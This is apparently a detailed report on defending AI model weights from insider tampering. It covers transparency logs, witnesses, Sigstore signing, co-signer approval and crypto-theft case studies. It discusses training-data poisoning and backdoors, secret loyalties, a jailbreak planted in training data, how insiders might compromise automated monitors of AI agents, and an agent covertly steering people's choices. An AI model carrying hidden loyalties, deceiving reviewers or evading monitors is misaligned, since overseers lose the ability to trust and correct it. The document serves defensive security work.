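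- Those two results combine to 3 × 69 + 7 × 64 = 655, which leaves 55, the root.

The operator signs a checkpoint saying that the log has four entries and root 55.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. Suppose a customer receives b210 with its signature, and the customer's software computes the entry's digest as 35. The operator sends two more numbers, 73 and 69. The software combines 73 with 35 to get 64, then 69 with 64 to get 55. Because 55 matches the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. The software does not have to download entries 1 and 2 to check this.

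If the operator later replaced entry 4 with a harmless one whose digest was 46, the right half would become 41 and the root 94. Anyone who had kept the old checkpoint would notice.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. When the log had three entries, its root was the combination of 69 and 73, which is 18, the last two digits of 3 × 69 + 7 × 73 = 718. To convince someone who kept that old root, the operator sends 69, 73 and 35. The checker combines 69 and 73 to get the old root, 18, then combines 73 with 35 to get 64, and 69 with 64 to get the new root, 55. The same 69 and 73 went into both roots, so the first three entries haven't changed.

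With this toy rule anyone could find false numbers that fit. With SHA-256 nobody knows how to.

The proofs are short because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. Thirty levels cover 2³⁰ (about a billion) entries, so an inclusion proof for a log that size needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Doubling the size of the log adds 32 bytes to an inclusion proof. These sizes are negligible next to a 140-gigabyte download of weights.

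### Split views and the witness rule

Neither proof can detect a split view, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Starting from the earlier log with three entries and root 18, the operator could add the harmless entry 46 and show the public a log with root 94. For one customer, the operator could add b210 instead and show a log with root 55. Both versions properly extend the old log, so both pass a consistency check against it. The customer gets a valid inclusion proof for b210, and the public never sees that entry.

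Witnesses exist to prevent split views. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof from the stored checkpoint to the new one and signs only if the proof is valid. A witness that has signed "four entries, root 94" will refuse to sign "four entries, root 55", because no honest log can have both.

If customers' software requires signatures from k of the n witnesses on each checkpoint, two conflicting views of the log need 2k signatures in total. The witnesses can supply at most n signatures without any of them signing both views, so at least 2k − n witnesses have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the software requires signatures from five of seven witnesses, at least 10 − 7 = 3 would have to sign both views.

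| Signatures required, out of 7 witnesses | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

Requiring only three of the seven witnesses to sign gives no protection, because the operator can show one view of the log to three witnesses and a different view to three others without corrupting anyone. Requiring five can withstand two dishonest witnesses, under a standard rule cited by Syta and colleagues that 3f + 1 witnesses with 2f + 1 required signatures can withstand f dishonest ones.

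The customer's software also has to count logs correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a software library for checking Sigstore signatures. Users could require proof from several independent logs, but the library counted entries without checking that they came from different logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

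Log witnesses do much less than co-signers. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate, only that everyone sees the same log. Because the job is mechanical, one witness can serve almost any log, and a vendor can have far more witnesses than co-signers. In an experiment by Syta and colleagues, about 8,000 simulated witnesses produced a joint signature in roughly two seconds, even with a 0.2-second delay on every exchange between two witnesses. A joint signature typically takes up less than 100 bytes and shows which witnesses were missing. Adding joint witness signatures to an existing certificate log took 315 lines of code.

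The witness group can't be open to everyone, because an attacker could enrol thousands of fake witnesses. Some manufacturers may worry that their witnesses will go offline or refuse to sign. For them, Syta and colleagues suggest that a device could require many witness signatures for automatic updates but few or none when the owner installs an update by hand. With model weights, an insider could exploit that exception by talking a customer through a manual installation.

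### One model signature in Sigstore

Sigstore combines most of these pieces. Suppose an engineer signs the approved weights, 3f9a, as release@vendor.example. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the steps:

1. The engineer logs in and receives a token confirming control of that address.
2. The signing program generates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the address and is typically valid for ten minutes.
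3. The program signs the model's manifest with the new key.
4. The program sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log, which adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof. The program no longer needs the signing key.
5. The vendor publishes the weights together with a small file that holds the signature, the certificate and the proof.

The customer's software recomputes the digests and checks the signature against the key in the certificate. It checks that the certificate came from Fulcio, that the signing happened during those ten minutes, and that the inclusion proof leads to a root that Rekor has signed. The customer also has to tell the software which address and login provider to expect, because otherwise a signature from anyone with a Google account would pass.

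None of this takes long compared with reading the files. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta of about 2,276 gigabytes. Computing the digests took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and everything else took less than a second. Checking the signature adds about six milliseconds to the time for the digests and needs no internet connection.

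If the engineer is one of the insiders and signs b210 in the same way, every step still works. But unlike signing with an ordinary private key, this leaves an entry in Rekor with the vendor's address and the time.

That entry holds the digest of what the engineer signed, the signature and the certificate, which contains the public key, the address, the login provider and the ten-minute period. For an automated job, the entry identifies the job and its code repository, according to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). The entry contains no weights, and the model's name and file list stay in the manifest, which the vendor publishes next to the weights.

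A vendor that keeps its weights private can therefore log its signatures and reveal little more than when it signed something. But a researcher who finds the entry for b210 cannot examine the altered weights without getting them from the vendor or from whoever received them. In Ford's example, the witnesses already had the suspicious iOS image.

### Rekor in 2026

Rekor exists in two versions, and most signatures still go to the older one. Sigstore opened version 2 for general use in October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a log that is cheaper to run, is periodically replaced by a new one, and relies on a separate service for the time of signing. Sigstore expected to move its users over within a couple of months. However, its later *Rekor evolution* explains that the public service will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", partly because the coming move to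 quantum-resistant signatures will also break older software and Sigstore would like to limit the disruption. Signers can still choose version 2.

NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why AICR, one of the company's software projects, moved to version 2 of the Rekor public log. The project's developers wanted to detect signatures that somebody else had made under its release identity. That identity belongs to an automated job with no email address or fixed key, and version 1 offers no way to search for it. The developers would have had to read every entry, but the log was growing about 50 times faster than they could read it. Version 2 lets readers fetch entries in bulk, about a hundred times faster, so NVIDIA can now watch the log for misuse of the project's identity.

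Sigstore's use of witnesses is less settled. According to the 2025 announcement, Sigstore would build them into version 2 "soon", and NVIDIA describes that version as having integrated witnessing. But its documentation doesn't name any witnesses or specify how many must sign a checkpoint. OmniWitness, an early witness network, did watch Sigstore's log, but that helps customers only if their software checks for the witnesses' signatures. The Google team working on this lists test witnesses on transparency.dev and says its production witness is still in preparation.

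Until customers' software enforces a witness rule, a customer who checks a model against Rekor is trusting Sigstore's operators not to keep two versions of the log. An insider group at an AI company would still have to corrupt a second organisation, which is a real obstacle. That obstacle disappears if the company runs its own private copy of Sigstore, because the group might then include the log's operator, and outside witnesses would be the only check on a split view.

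### The argument for logging models

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue for applying all this to AI models. Some of them maintain Sigstore, so they are arguing for their own tool. They think technical measures can't reliably prevent attacks on models, because many attacks rely on old problems like stolen passwords and malicious software. For example, researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and anyone who held one might have been able to upload a model under somebody else's name. Since prevention is difficult, they look to Certificate Transparency for a way to detect misuse.

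They also respond to the objection that logging is premature and too expensive. They cite the timings for Llama on expense, and they answer the claim that AI tools are changing too fast by saying that model-sharing sites can sign uploads automatically, without any change to the tools that train models. Automatic signing could also solve the problem of low take-up. Hugging Face already lets publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but fewer than 2% of its models use the feature. However, an insider with upload rights would then need no extra step to get an altered model signed, so automatic signing would record what the insider did without slowing it down.

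The central claim is that a user who checks a logged signature can be sure of getting the same version as everyone else, rather than one aimed at them. This holds only if somebody also reads the log. If the insider group logs both the genuine weights (hash 3f9a) and the altered weights (hash b210), the targeted customer's software receives a valid inclusion proof for b210 and accepts it. The log prevents the insiders from keeping the second version secret, but not from issuing it.

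Syta and colleagues proposed closing this gap by having the witnesses check that each version number belongs to only one file. Rekor's entries contain no version number, so the publisher has to do the checking. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that users are protected from tampered models if publishers watch the log and confirm that every signature was intentional. That works well against a thief outside the company, but whether it works against insiders depends on who at the publisher is watching.

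Sigstore's launch post for the model-signing software makes a similar claim, that logging helps ensure that "a rogue insider" can't release models in the company's name. An insider can still release them, but can't erase the evidence from the log. That is still useful because, as Trail of Bits explains, an attacker may be able to hide the other traces that an attack on a company's release process usually leaves, such as build system records. People who administer those systems are especially well placed to hide such traces, but they can't remove entries from a public log.

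Meiklejohn and colleagues say that a signature reveals nothing about how a model behaves or how it was trained. In one of their own examples, news reports said in October 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. A log of signatures couldn't have exposed the interference, because it happened before there was anything to sign.

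For that stage they also propose that the developer publish a short cryptographic commitment to its training data, so that it could later prove whether a given item was in the data without revealing the rest. This would help settle a copyright claim, but it would be much less useful against insiders who had added poisoned examples. An investigator would have to know which examples to ask about, and the insiders might have left them out of the list the developer committed to.

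### What an entry proves

Rekor's entry for b210 would show that someone who could log in as release@vendor.example signed that digest at about the recorded time. The address may not identify the signer, because several engineers may share a release account or be able to start the automated job that signs, and an insider could have used a colleague's login. In version 1 the log itself supplies the time, so the time is only as reliable as the log's operator. Version 2 takes it from a separate timestamp service.

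The log entry doesn't show whether anyone had approved the weights. The entries for 3f9a and b210 look alike, and only someone with the reference digest can tell which one is wrong. If the insiders altered the weights before approval, there is only one entry, and it matches the reference digest. A log entry also doesn't show where the weights are running, so a vendor could log 3f9a and serve b210 from its own machines.

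An inclusion proof shows that a signature is in the log, but somebody has to read the rest of the log to check that the vendor signed nothing else under that name. Even someone who reads all of it won't find a signature that the vendor made with an ordinary private key and never logged, and customers whose software doesn't require a log entry will accept that signature too.

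## The case that signing controls act too late

Co-signers and log readers can catch a swap because the altered weights' digest doesn't match the approved one. Insiders can avoid this check by altering the weights before anyone approves them.

Suppose the group alters the model in March, while it is still in training. In June, the reviewers test and approve the finished weights, so b210 becomes the reference digest. All five co-signers find that the release matches it and sign. The log adds an entry, honest witnesses sign the log's checkpoint, and every customer's software accepts the altered weights.

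The group needed no share of the key and no help from the log's operator, and the honest people all did their jobs properly. On this view, signing controls protect only the last few days of a process that takes months, so sensible insiders will act earlier. The controls could even help the group, because five signatures and a public record give customers more reason to trust the weights they received.

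### What a matching digest shows

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about blockchains, which are append-only records that many computers maintain together. The survey lists as a misconception the idea that recording a model's training data and outputs on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy.

People who argue that signing controls act too late give several reasons. A record of where the training data came from is only an unproven claim. Even someone who knew exactly what the data contained couldn't work out how the model would behave, because the training procedure and the computers that ran it also affect the result. Repeating the training wouldn't settle the matter, since most training involves randomness and a second run would produce different weights. And nobody has a generally effective way to find deliberate manipulation by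 examining the weights.

A customer learns even less from a digest, which only identifies the model. Allen and colleagues note that people who download openly available weights can use a published digest to confirm that they have the authentic, unmodified model. They mention Certificate Transparency as a similar idea, but a false web certificate is easier to recognise because Google, for example, knows whether it asked for a certificate for google.com. When insiders have altered a model before approval, the vendor believes that b210 is correct.

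Testing does not reliably reveal a hidden loyalty either, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

Two incidents in 2025 involved official releases, so a valid signature would have made no difference. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to *AI Integrity*, this let users get around the model's safety rules. In July, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites the case to show what an undisclosed loyalty, deliberate or not, could look like in a released model.

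### Where attackers are likely to act

*AI Integrity* treats tampering with training data, which can happen in pre-training or post-training, as the main danger. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it public. Outsiders can plant material there, but they can't control whether it survives the company's filters or has the effect they want. Post-training is a later, smaller stage that shapes how the model behaves. Most of its data is private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. Insiders can also study the filters, and companies may check this data less strictly because they associate poisoned data with the public internet.

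Data filters help less than their accuracy suggests. Anthropic researchers found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. *AI Integrity* applies that figure to a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the units of text that models read. At 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents come to about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of the planted material, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about three in every million training tokens. The calculation assumes that a far larger model would need the same number of documents, which nobody has tested.

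*AI Integrity* considers direct changes to the weights less worrying than swapping in a different model. Setting some weights to zero leaves an obvious trace, and adding random noise makes the model measurably worse than the copies developers routinely save during training. A swapped model is harder to spot because it was properly trained and can perform normally. To guard against swaps, *AI Integrity* recommends signing the saved copies at each stage of development.

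### No fixed digest during training

Signing saved copies works less well during training, because every update changes the weights and therefore their digest. A run with 100,000 updates has 100,000 correct digests, and nobody can predict any of them.

A company could easily record a digest of the weights after every update, since 100,000 digests of 32 bytes take up 3.2 megabytes. But a digest is little use to an investigator without the weights it came from, and saving all the weights of a 140-gigabyte model after each of 100,000 updates would take 14 petabytes. *AI Integrity* suggests that developers might also need to keep the data, settings and random numbers behind each update, and it predicts that storage will become a major bottleneck.

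With those records, an auditor could replay part of the training. For example, the auditor could load the weights saved after update 40,000, apply the recorded data and settings for update 40,001, and compare the digest of the result with the recorded one. Replaying a sample may be enough. If insiders had interfered with 100 of the 100,000 updates and the auditor replayed 1,000 at random, the chance of replaying at least one of the altered updates would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

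At present, even a run nobody had tampered with would usually fail this check. Large training runs spread the arithmetic over many chips, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The rounding then differs slightly, and one different digit changes the whole digest. *AI Integrity* calls for research into training runs that give identical results when repeated.

Even perfect replay of the training run would miss insiders who put altered examples into the recorded data, because the auditor would train on the same examples and get the same digest. A cryptographic proof that certain weights came from certain data has the same limitation. Allen and colleagues also report that proofs for training are much harder to produce than proofs for a single answer from a finished model.

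### Executives who can override the controls

*AI Integrity* rates foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, partly because insiders risk prosecution. Among insiders, it is especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. It expects the temptation to be greatest if a breakthrough suddenly makes a company's models far more powerful.

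*AI Integrity* cites the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. Volkswagen is the closest parallel. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators approved cars that already had this software, and Volkswagen sold them as approved, so comparing the cars on sale with the approved ones would have revealed nothing. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road.

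An executive who can redirect a model's training doesn't need to order anyone to sign the altered weights, because co-signers inside and outside the company will approve them in good faith.

The security levels that *AI Integrity* proposes don't fit this threat well. The lowest level groups insiders with criminal gangs and assumes attackers have up to $1 million and about ten experienced people. The highest assumes a thousand people and almost $1 billion. An executive's advantage comes from authority, so they may act alone and spend nothing.

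*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to the training process. The system would check every request, and nobody, including executives, would get access because of rank. These rules are hard to enforce against a chief executive, because an employee who refuses a request can lose their job. They are stronger if a board member or regulator receives a record of each request as it is made.

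### What *AI Integrity* still recommends

*AI Integrity* still recommends late controls, including authorisation of each model by several people before customers use it and an independent check that the running model matches the authorised version. It also recommends that the company record who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it is supposed to behave.

It also recommends periodically checking that the models on a company's servers still match their reference digests, ideally through hardware the operators can't interfere with. Public logs can't provide this check because they don't show which weights a vendor is running.

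Other recommendations apply similar controls earlier, to the training data. Several people should approve any changes, and the company should store the data where it can't be edited later. It should log every filter and transformation and periodically recompute the data's digests. These checks are more practical than checks on half-trained weights, because a finished dataset doesn't change and can have its own reference digest. They would expose an insider who edited the data after its approval, but not one who had added bad examples before then.

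These measures slow down the people who build models, and *AI Integrity* warns that companies may not adopt them unless they become easier to use. It also suggests that governments buy models from several developers and have them check one another's work. That could help even if nobody finds the alteration, since a group inside one company is unlikely to control its competitors' models as well.

### What closing the late routes achieves

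Defenders of signing controls reply that alteration before approval is the obvious choice only if the company has already made later changes difficult. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, sets out three possible states of security at AI companies:

| | Company prevents swaps | Company audits the finished model | Company tracks all training data |
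|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies are currently in Plan C, where the easiest attack is probably to replace a widely used model with one that was never audited. Better auditing can't prevent that. Under Plan B, the attacker has to get an altered model past the audit. Under Plan A, the attacker also has to get the alteration into data that the company has recorded in a form nobody can secretly change. Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end but thinks defenders would have a strong advantage under Plan A.

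Signing controls can provide only part of what separates Plan B from Plan C, because preventing swaps also means protecting the standing instructions that a company gives its model, which aren't part of the weights. An insider could change the model's behaviour by changing those instructions, without affecting the weights' digest.

How easily an insider could swap in altered weights depends on the company. Storage systems can keep old versions and detect changed files, and colleagues who use the main model every day may notice if it behaves differently. At a well-run company, an insider might find it easier to propose an altered model as an improvement and let colleagues adopt it through the normal process. But then the model has to perform well enough for them to choose it, and there is a record of who proposed it. The company can make this harder by having several teams each contribute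 part of the final model.

Tampering early is also less reliable. Later training may weaken or remove the alteration, and the group may not know whether it survived until the reviewers have begun testing. A group that swaps the weights after approval avoids both problems.

The reply is convincing for ordinary employees. A company that requires three signatures but leaves its training data open to any engineer moves the attack to an earlier stage without making it much harder. If it also protects the data, the attackers have to involve more people or leave more evidence.

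### Keeping the exact version for later

Even if altered weights pass every check, a log entry commits the vendor to one exact version. Years later, when better methods of examining models may exist, an investigator can check an old copy's digest against the log to confirm that it is the version the vendor signed. The vendor can't substitute a cleaned-up version and claim it was the original.

The investigator still needs a copy of the weights. A vendor that kept its weights private may have deleted them when it retired the model, so vendors would have to preserve old weights for the log to be useful in this way.

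The log can also help limit the damage. *AI Integrity* opens with a fictional 2028 scenario in which Chinese intelligence compromises a widely used coding model and researchers find out nine months after its release. By then the model has written so much software that companies and governments have to treat everything they updated in those months as suspect. If the vendor had released three versions in that time and only one was altered, customers who had recorded which digest produced which code could have repaired just the code from that version. Customers would have to keep those records themselves, because the log records when a vendor signed a model but not where anyone used it.

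### When AI agents do the training work

Forcing insiders into the training process helps only if somebody there might notice them. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result.

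An insider who once needed help from a data engineer and a training engineer may now only need to instruct AI agents. The agents might refuse, but AI companies have internal versions of their models that refuse much less. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned about agents with harmful goals of their own, but having fewer people in the process also leaves fewer who could catch a human insider.

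Agents leave better records than people, because a company can keep a transcript of almost everything an agent does, while two engineers can talk without leaving any record. But people read very few of the transcripts. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 a week, at most one in a million of the total.

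The reply therefore depends heavily on automated monitors, which can work quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although it took two and a half hours to stop the run. There is less evidence about how often people catch what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this by planting flaws in the agents' work, much as US airport security adds images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone with access to the training process might be able to compromise the monitor too.

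The insider still has to tell the agents what to do, usually in ordinary language. A company can concentrate its monitoring on these requests, which contain a tiny amount of text compared with what the agents produce. Some requests will resemble legitimate research on hidden loyalties, so reviewers need to know which projects the company has authorised.

People still decide whether to release a model, but they may rely on agents to run the tests and summarise the results. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. An insider who controls the agents that summarise the tests could therefore influence the reviewers, and the co-signers would then sign whatever the reviewers approved.

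The strength of the reply therefore depends on who controls the transcripts and the monitors. If the insider group administers both, closing the late routes achieves much less than it did when training took many people. A company can prevent the group from secretly editing the transcripts by recording a digest of each one in a witnessed log. At 32 bytes each, the digests of 100 million transcripts a week would take up 3.2 gigabytes. Someone outside the group would still have to search the transcripts.

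## Whether co-signers can tell what they are signing

Even a vendor that guards its training process well relies on its co-signers to sign only the approved file. If they sign whatever the release team sends them, an insider with one share of a 3-of-5 key needs no accomplices, because two honest colleagues will sign the altered file, b210, believing it is the approved one, 3f9a. The earlier estimate of 0.12% counted only corrupt co-signers, not honest ones who sign the wrong file by mistake.

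Model signing is too new to show how often co-signers make mistakes. Cryptocurrency companies have more experience with shared approval, and investigators have closely examined their largest losses. These companies often keep money in a multisignature wallet, or multisig, a program on a blockchain that pays out only after a set number of its owners have signed the same transaction. Each owner signs separately with their own key, as in The Update Framework.

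### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit began a routine transfer from a cold wallet, kept offline for storage, to an internet-connected one. The cold wallet was a multisig that needed at least three signers, and Bybit managed it through the website of an outside company, Safe. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said two hours after the theft that all the signers had seen the correct address on the genuine Safe page.

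The transaction they actually signed was a delegated call, which runs external code with the wallet's own powers. That code replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written, which included a function called "sweepETH" for emptying the wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion.

Sikder (2025), *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft for Bybit, found that someone had planted malicious code in the files that made up Safe's website. The code disappeared two minutes after the theft. The attackers appear to have got in through a single Safe developer's computer, and CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe's own statement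 also blamed a compromised machine. This route was easier than the one Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested on the day of the theft, in which the attackers compromised several signers' devices and would have had to break into another device for each extra signer.

All the signatures were genuine and the cryptography worked. But every signer relied on the same web page to know what they were signing, so a rule requiring ten signers would have failed in the same way.

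### Drift, April 2026

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million to attackers on 1 April 2026. Any two members of its five-member Security Council could use the platform's administrative powers with immediate effect. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how the attackers collected two approvals in advance.

An ordinary Solana transaction expires about 60 to 90 seconds after someone prepares it, so a person tricked into signing one is in danger only briefly. A durable nonce, a Solana feature unrelated to the nonces in FROST, removes the time limit. More than a year before the theft, OtterSec (2025) had pointed out that a transaction with a durable nonce can be signed now and submitted at any later time.

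By 23 March the attackers had apparently obtained signatures of this kind from two council members. On 27 March Drift replaced a member, as planned, which made the collected signatures useless. By 30 March the attackers again had two. On 1 April they waited until Drift had made a routine test withdrawal, and about a minute later submitted both approvals and took over the administrative powers. They then made the system accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans and withdrew real assets in 31 transactions over about 12 minutes.

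It is less clear than in the Bybit case what the two members saw on their screens. Drift used the phrase "transaction misrepresentation", which c4lvin (2026), in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, takes to mean that the attackers disguised the transfer of control as routine business. BlockSec likewise blames phishing or misleading requests and finds that nobody stole the signers' keys.

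Drift's later post-mortem complicates this. According to The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*, the attackers spent six months posing as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited $1 million of their own money. They may have infected one contributor's device through a shared code repository and another's through a test version of an app. If those devices belonged to signers, malware may have altered what the signers saw, in which case better training in reading requests would not have helped.

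A signature on model weights also has no expiry date unless the vendor adds one. With separate signatures, an insider could get one co-signer to approve b210 during a busy launch, get another to approve it weeks later, and use both signatures at any time after that. BlockSec suspects that the change of council members helped the attackers, because signers expect unusual requests at such a time. An insider would have similar cover in the last week before a model release, when files are being corrected and rebuilt.

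Ten days before the Drift theft, the cryptocurrency project Resolv lost money because a single key controlled a critical function. c4lvin contrasts this with Drift, which had shared approval but set the threshold low. A threshold of three would have forced the attackers to mislead another person, which they might have managed, since they had already misled two members of the council twice in about a week.

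### One tool behind several signatures

The Bybit theft was a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be separate. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) observe in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that threshold signing doesn't prevent such failures, because every co-signer may trust the same compromised approval service.

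Suppose the five co-signers at an AI vendor all rely on an internal web page that compares each release with the approved weights. When the file is wrong, the page still reports a match 2% of the time. The chance that at least three co-signers approve a wrong file is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, and the page accounts for roughly 95% of it. As with a boss who can sway every co-signer, requiring all five signatures barely helps.

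Giving each co-signer a separate checking tool helps far more, even if every tool is just as unreliable. Each co-signer then has a 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% chance of approving a wrong file because they are corrupt or misled. The chance that three or more of the five do so is 0.3%.

| How the five co-signers check a release (3-of-5) | Chance that they approve a wrong file |
|---|---|
| No checking errors, 5% of co-signers corrupt | 0.12% |
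| One shared tool that errs 2% of the time | 2.1% |
| Three such tools, serving two, two and one co-signers | 0.8% |
| Five such tools, one each | 0.3% |

With a 3-of-5 key, no tool should serve more than two co-signers, since a fault in a tool that serves three can mislead enough people to produce a signature. Five co-signers therefore need at least three tools. Using three tools is still riskier than using five, because a fault that misleads two co-signers leaves the insiders needing only one more.

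These figures apply only if the tools fail by accident and independently of one another. An insider who administers the release page can make it show a match when altered weights come up for signing, so the relevant figure is the chance that the group controls the page. For engineers who run the release process, that chance could be close to 100%.

Keeping key shares together causes the same problem. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* lists a $36 million loss at Humanity Protocol, where two wallets each needed three signatures but all the keys were on one laptop. Five co-signers are similarly exposed if one administrator can reset the accounts that hold their shares.

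Syed and colleagues require every group able to produce a signature to include an honest participant who checks independently. In a t-of-n arrangement, no more than t − 1 co-signers can therefore be corrupt or careless, so at least n − t + 1 must be honest and check. A 3-of-5 key needs three such people, and Drift's 2-of-5 rule needed four. A 4-of-5 key needs only two, but absences would block releases more often.

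### When nobody has to approve

In the largest theft on record, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, and there were no human signers to mislead. Exchanges keep some money in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that payments from these wallets need no human approval. Binance reported the next day, in its *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key.

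*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes the company's fuller account from early November. The attackers compromised an engineer's computer through a fake job interview, reached two more devices, and used stolen employee credentials to make an internal signing service send the first payments. The service could not distinguish an attacker from an employee. Binance noticed the early transfers, but it had to work out how to revoke access while money was still leaving.

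An AI vendor could make the same mistake by running its co-signers as five automated services that approve any request from the release system. No machine could sign alone, but anyone who could submit a request would get a signature. Vendors have less excuse than exchanges, because most releases can wait a day.

### Refusals leave little evidence

Neither the Bybit case nor the Drift case includes a co-signer who stopped a bad transaction by refusing to sign. Such refusals may happen without being reported, because no money goes missing and outside investigators usually have nothing to write about. Drift's attackers may have approached other council members who declined, but the blockchain wouldn't show this because it records only the signatures people gave.

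Drift's change of council members on 27 March is the closest thing to a counter-example. It invalidated two approvals the attackers had obtained, but Drift had scheduled the change for other reasons, and the attackers obtained new ones within about three days. An equivalent rule for weights would make approvals expire whenever the vendor changes its co-signers, or after a fixed number of days if that comes first.

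Binance says its security measures stopped 57 attempts by North Korean groups to breach the company in 2026. No co-signer was involved, but the number gives some idea of how many attacks fail for each one that succeeds. Thefts can therefore show how shared approval fails, but not how often co-signers catch a bad request.

A vendor could measure this itself by occasionally sending its co-signers a wrong digest and counting how many approve it, much as Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the work of AI agents. If 149 tests produced no mistakes, that would be reasonable evidence that co-signers approve fewer than 2% of wrong files, because at a 2% rate there is only about a 5% chance of that result (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). Spread over five people, that is about 30 tests each, and many vendors will not sign that many real models in a year. Co-signers might also start to treat every odd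 request as a drill, so they would need to report each one as if it were real.

### How a model release differs from a payment

A signer can read the contents of a payment. The Ethereum Foundation's *Multisig SOP*, a procedure for signers, has them decode the transaction, simulate it, compute its hashes with a separate program, and compare everything with what the wallet displays. It also forbids signing an untrusted delegated call. A Bybit signer who had followed these steps with a tool that didn't depend on Safe's website would very probably have noticed that the transaction wasn't a transfer.

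Nobody can decode a model's weights to see how it will behave, and a digest only identifies the weights. Reviewers can test the model, but this takes a long time and can still miss a narrow secret loyalty. Co-signers therefore compare the model's digest with a reference digest, and this check is only as reliable as the work that went into the reference.

In other respects, co-signing a model should be easier. A vendor controls its release schedule, so giving a co-signer an afternoon to check a file will seldom do the company much harm. An urgent correction is the exception, so an insider might well present altered weights as one.

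An insider also already has the trust that Drift's attackers spent six months and a million dollars winning with false identities. The co-signer may have worked with the person making the request for years and would feel awkward asking for proof. Security Alliance's *Transaction Verification and Signing*, a checklist for cryptocurrency teams, warns that a message from a fellow co-signer is not sufficient confirmation. This advice matters even more when the fellow co-signer may be the attacker.

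People also notice stolen money quickly. Binance detected unusual transfers during the theft, and Drift suspended deposits and withdrawals within hours. Altering weights removes nothing from anyone's account, so a misled co-signer and the vendor might never learn that the approval process had failed.

### What an informed approval requires

Security Alliance's *Verifying Multisig Transactions* says a multisig's security relies on each signer independently verifying what they sign. For weights, each co-signer would need to take the following steps.

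1. Compute the digest independently. The co-signer downloads the files that customers will receive and runs the hash function on a machine that the release team doesn't administer. Syed and colleagues apply the same rule to payments, where each signer works out the digest from the transaction itself and never accepts one that the requesting system supplies. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing 140 gigabytes takes about five minutes.

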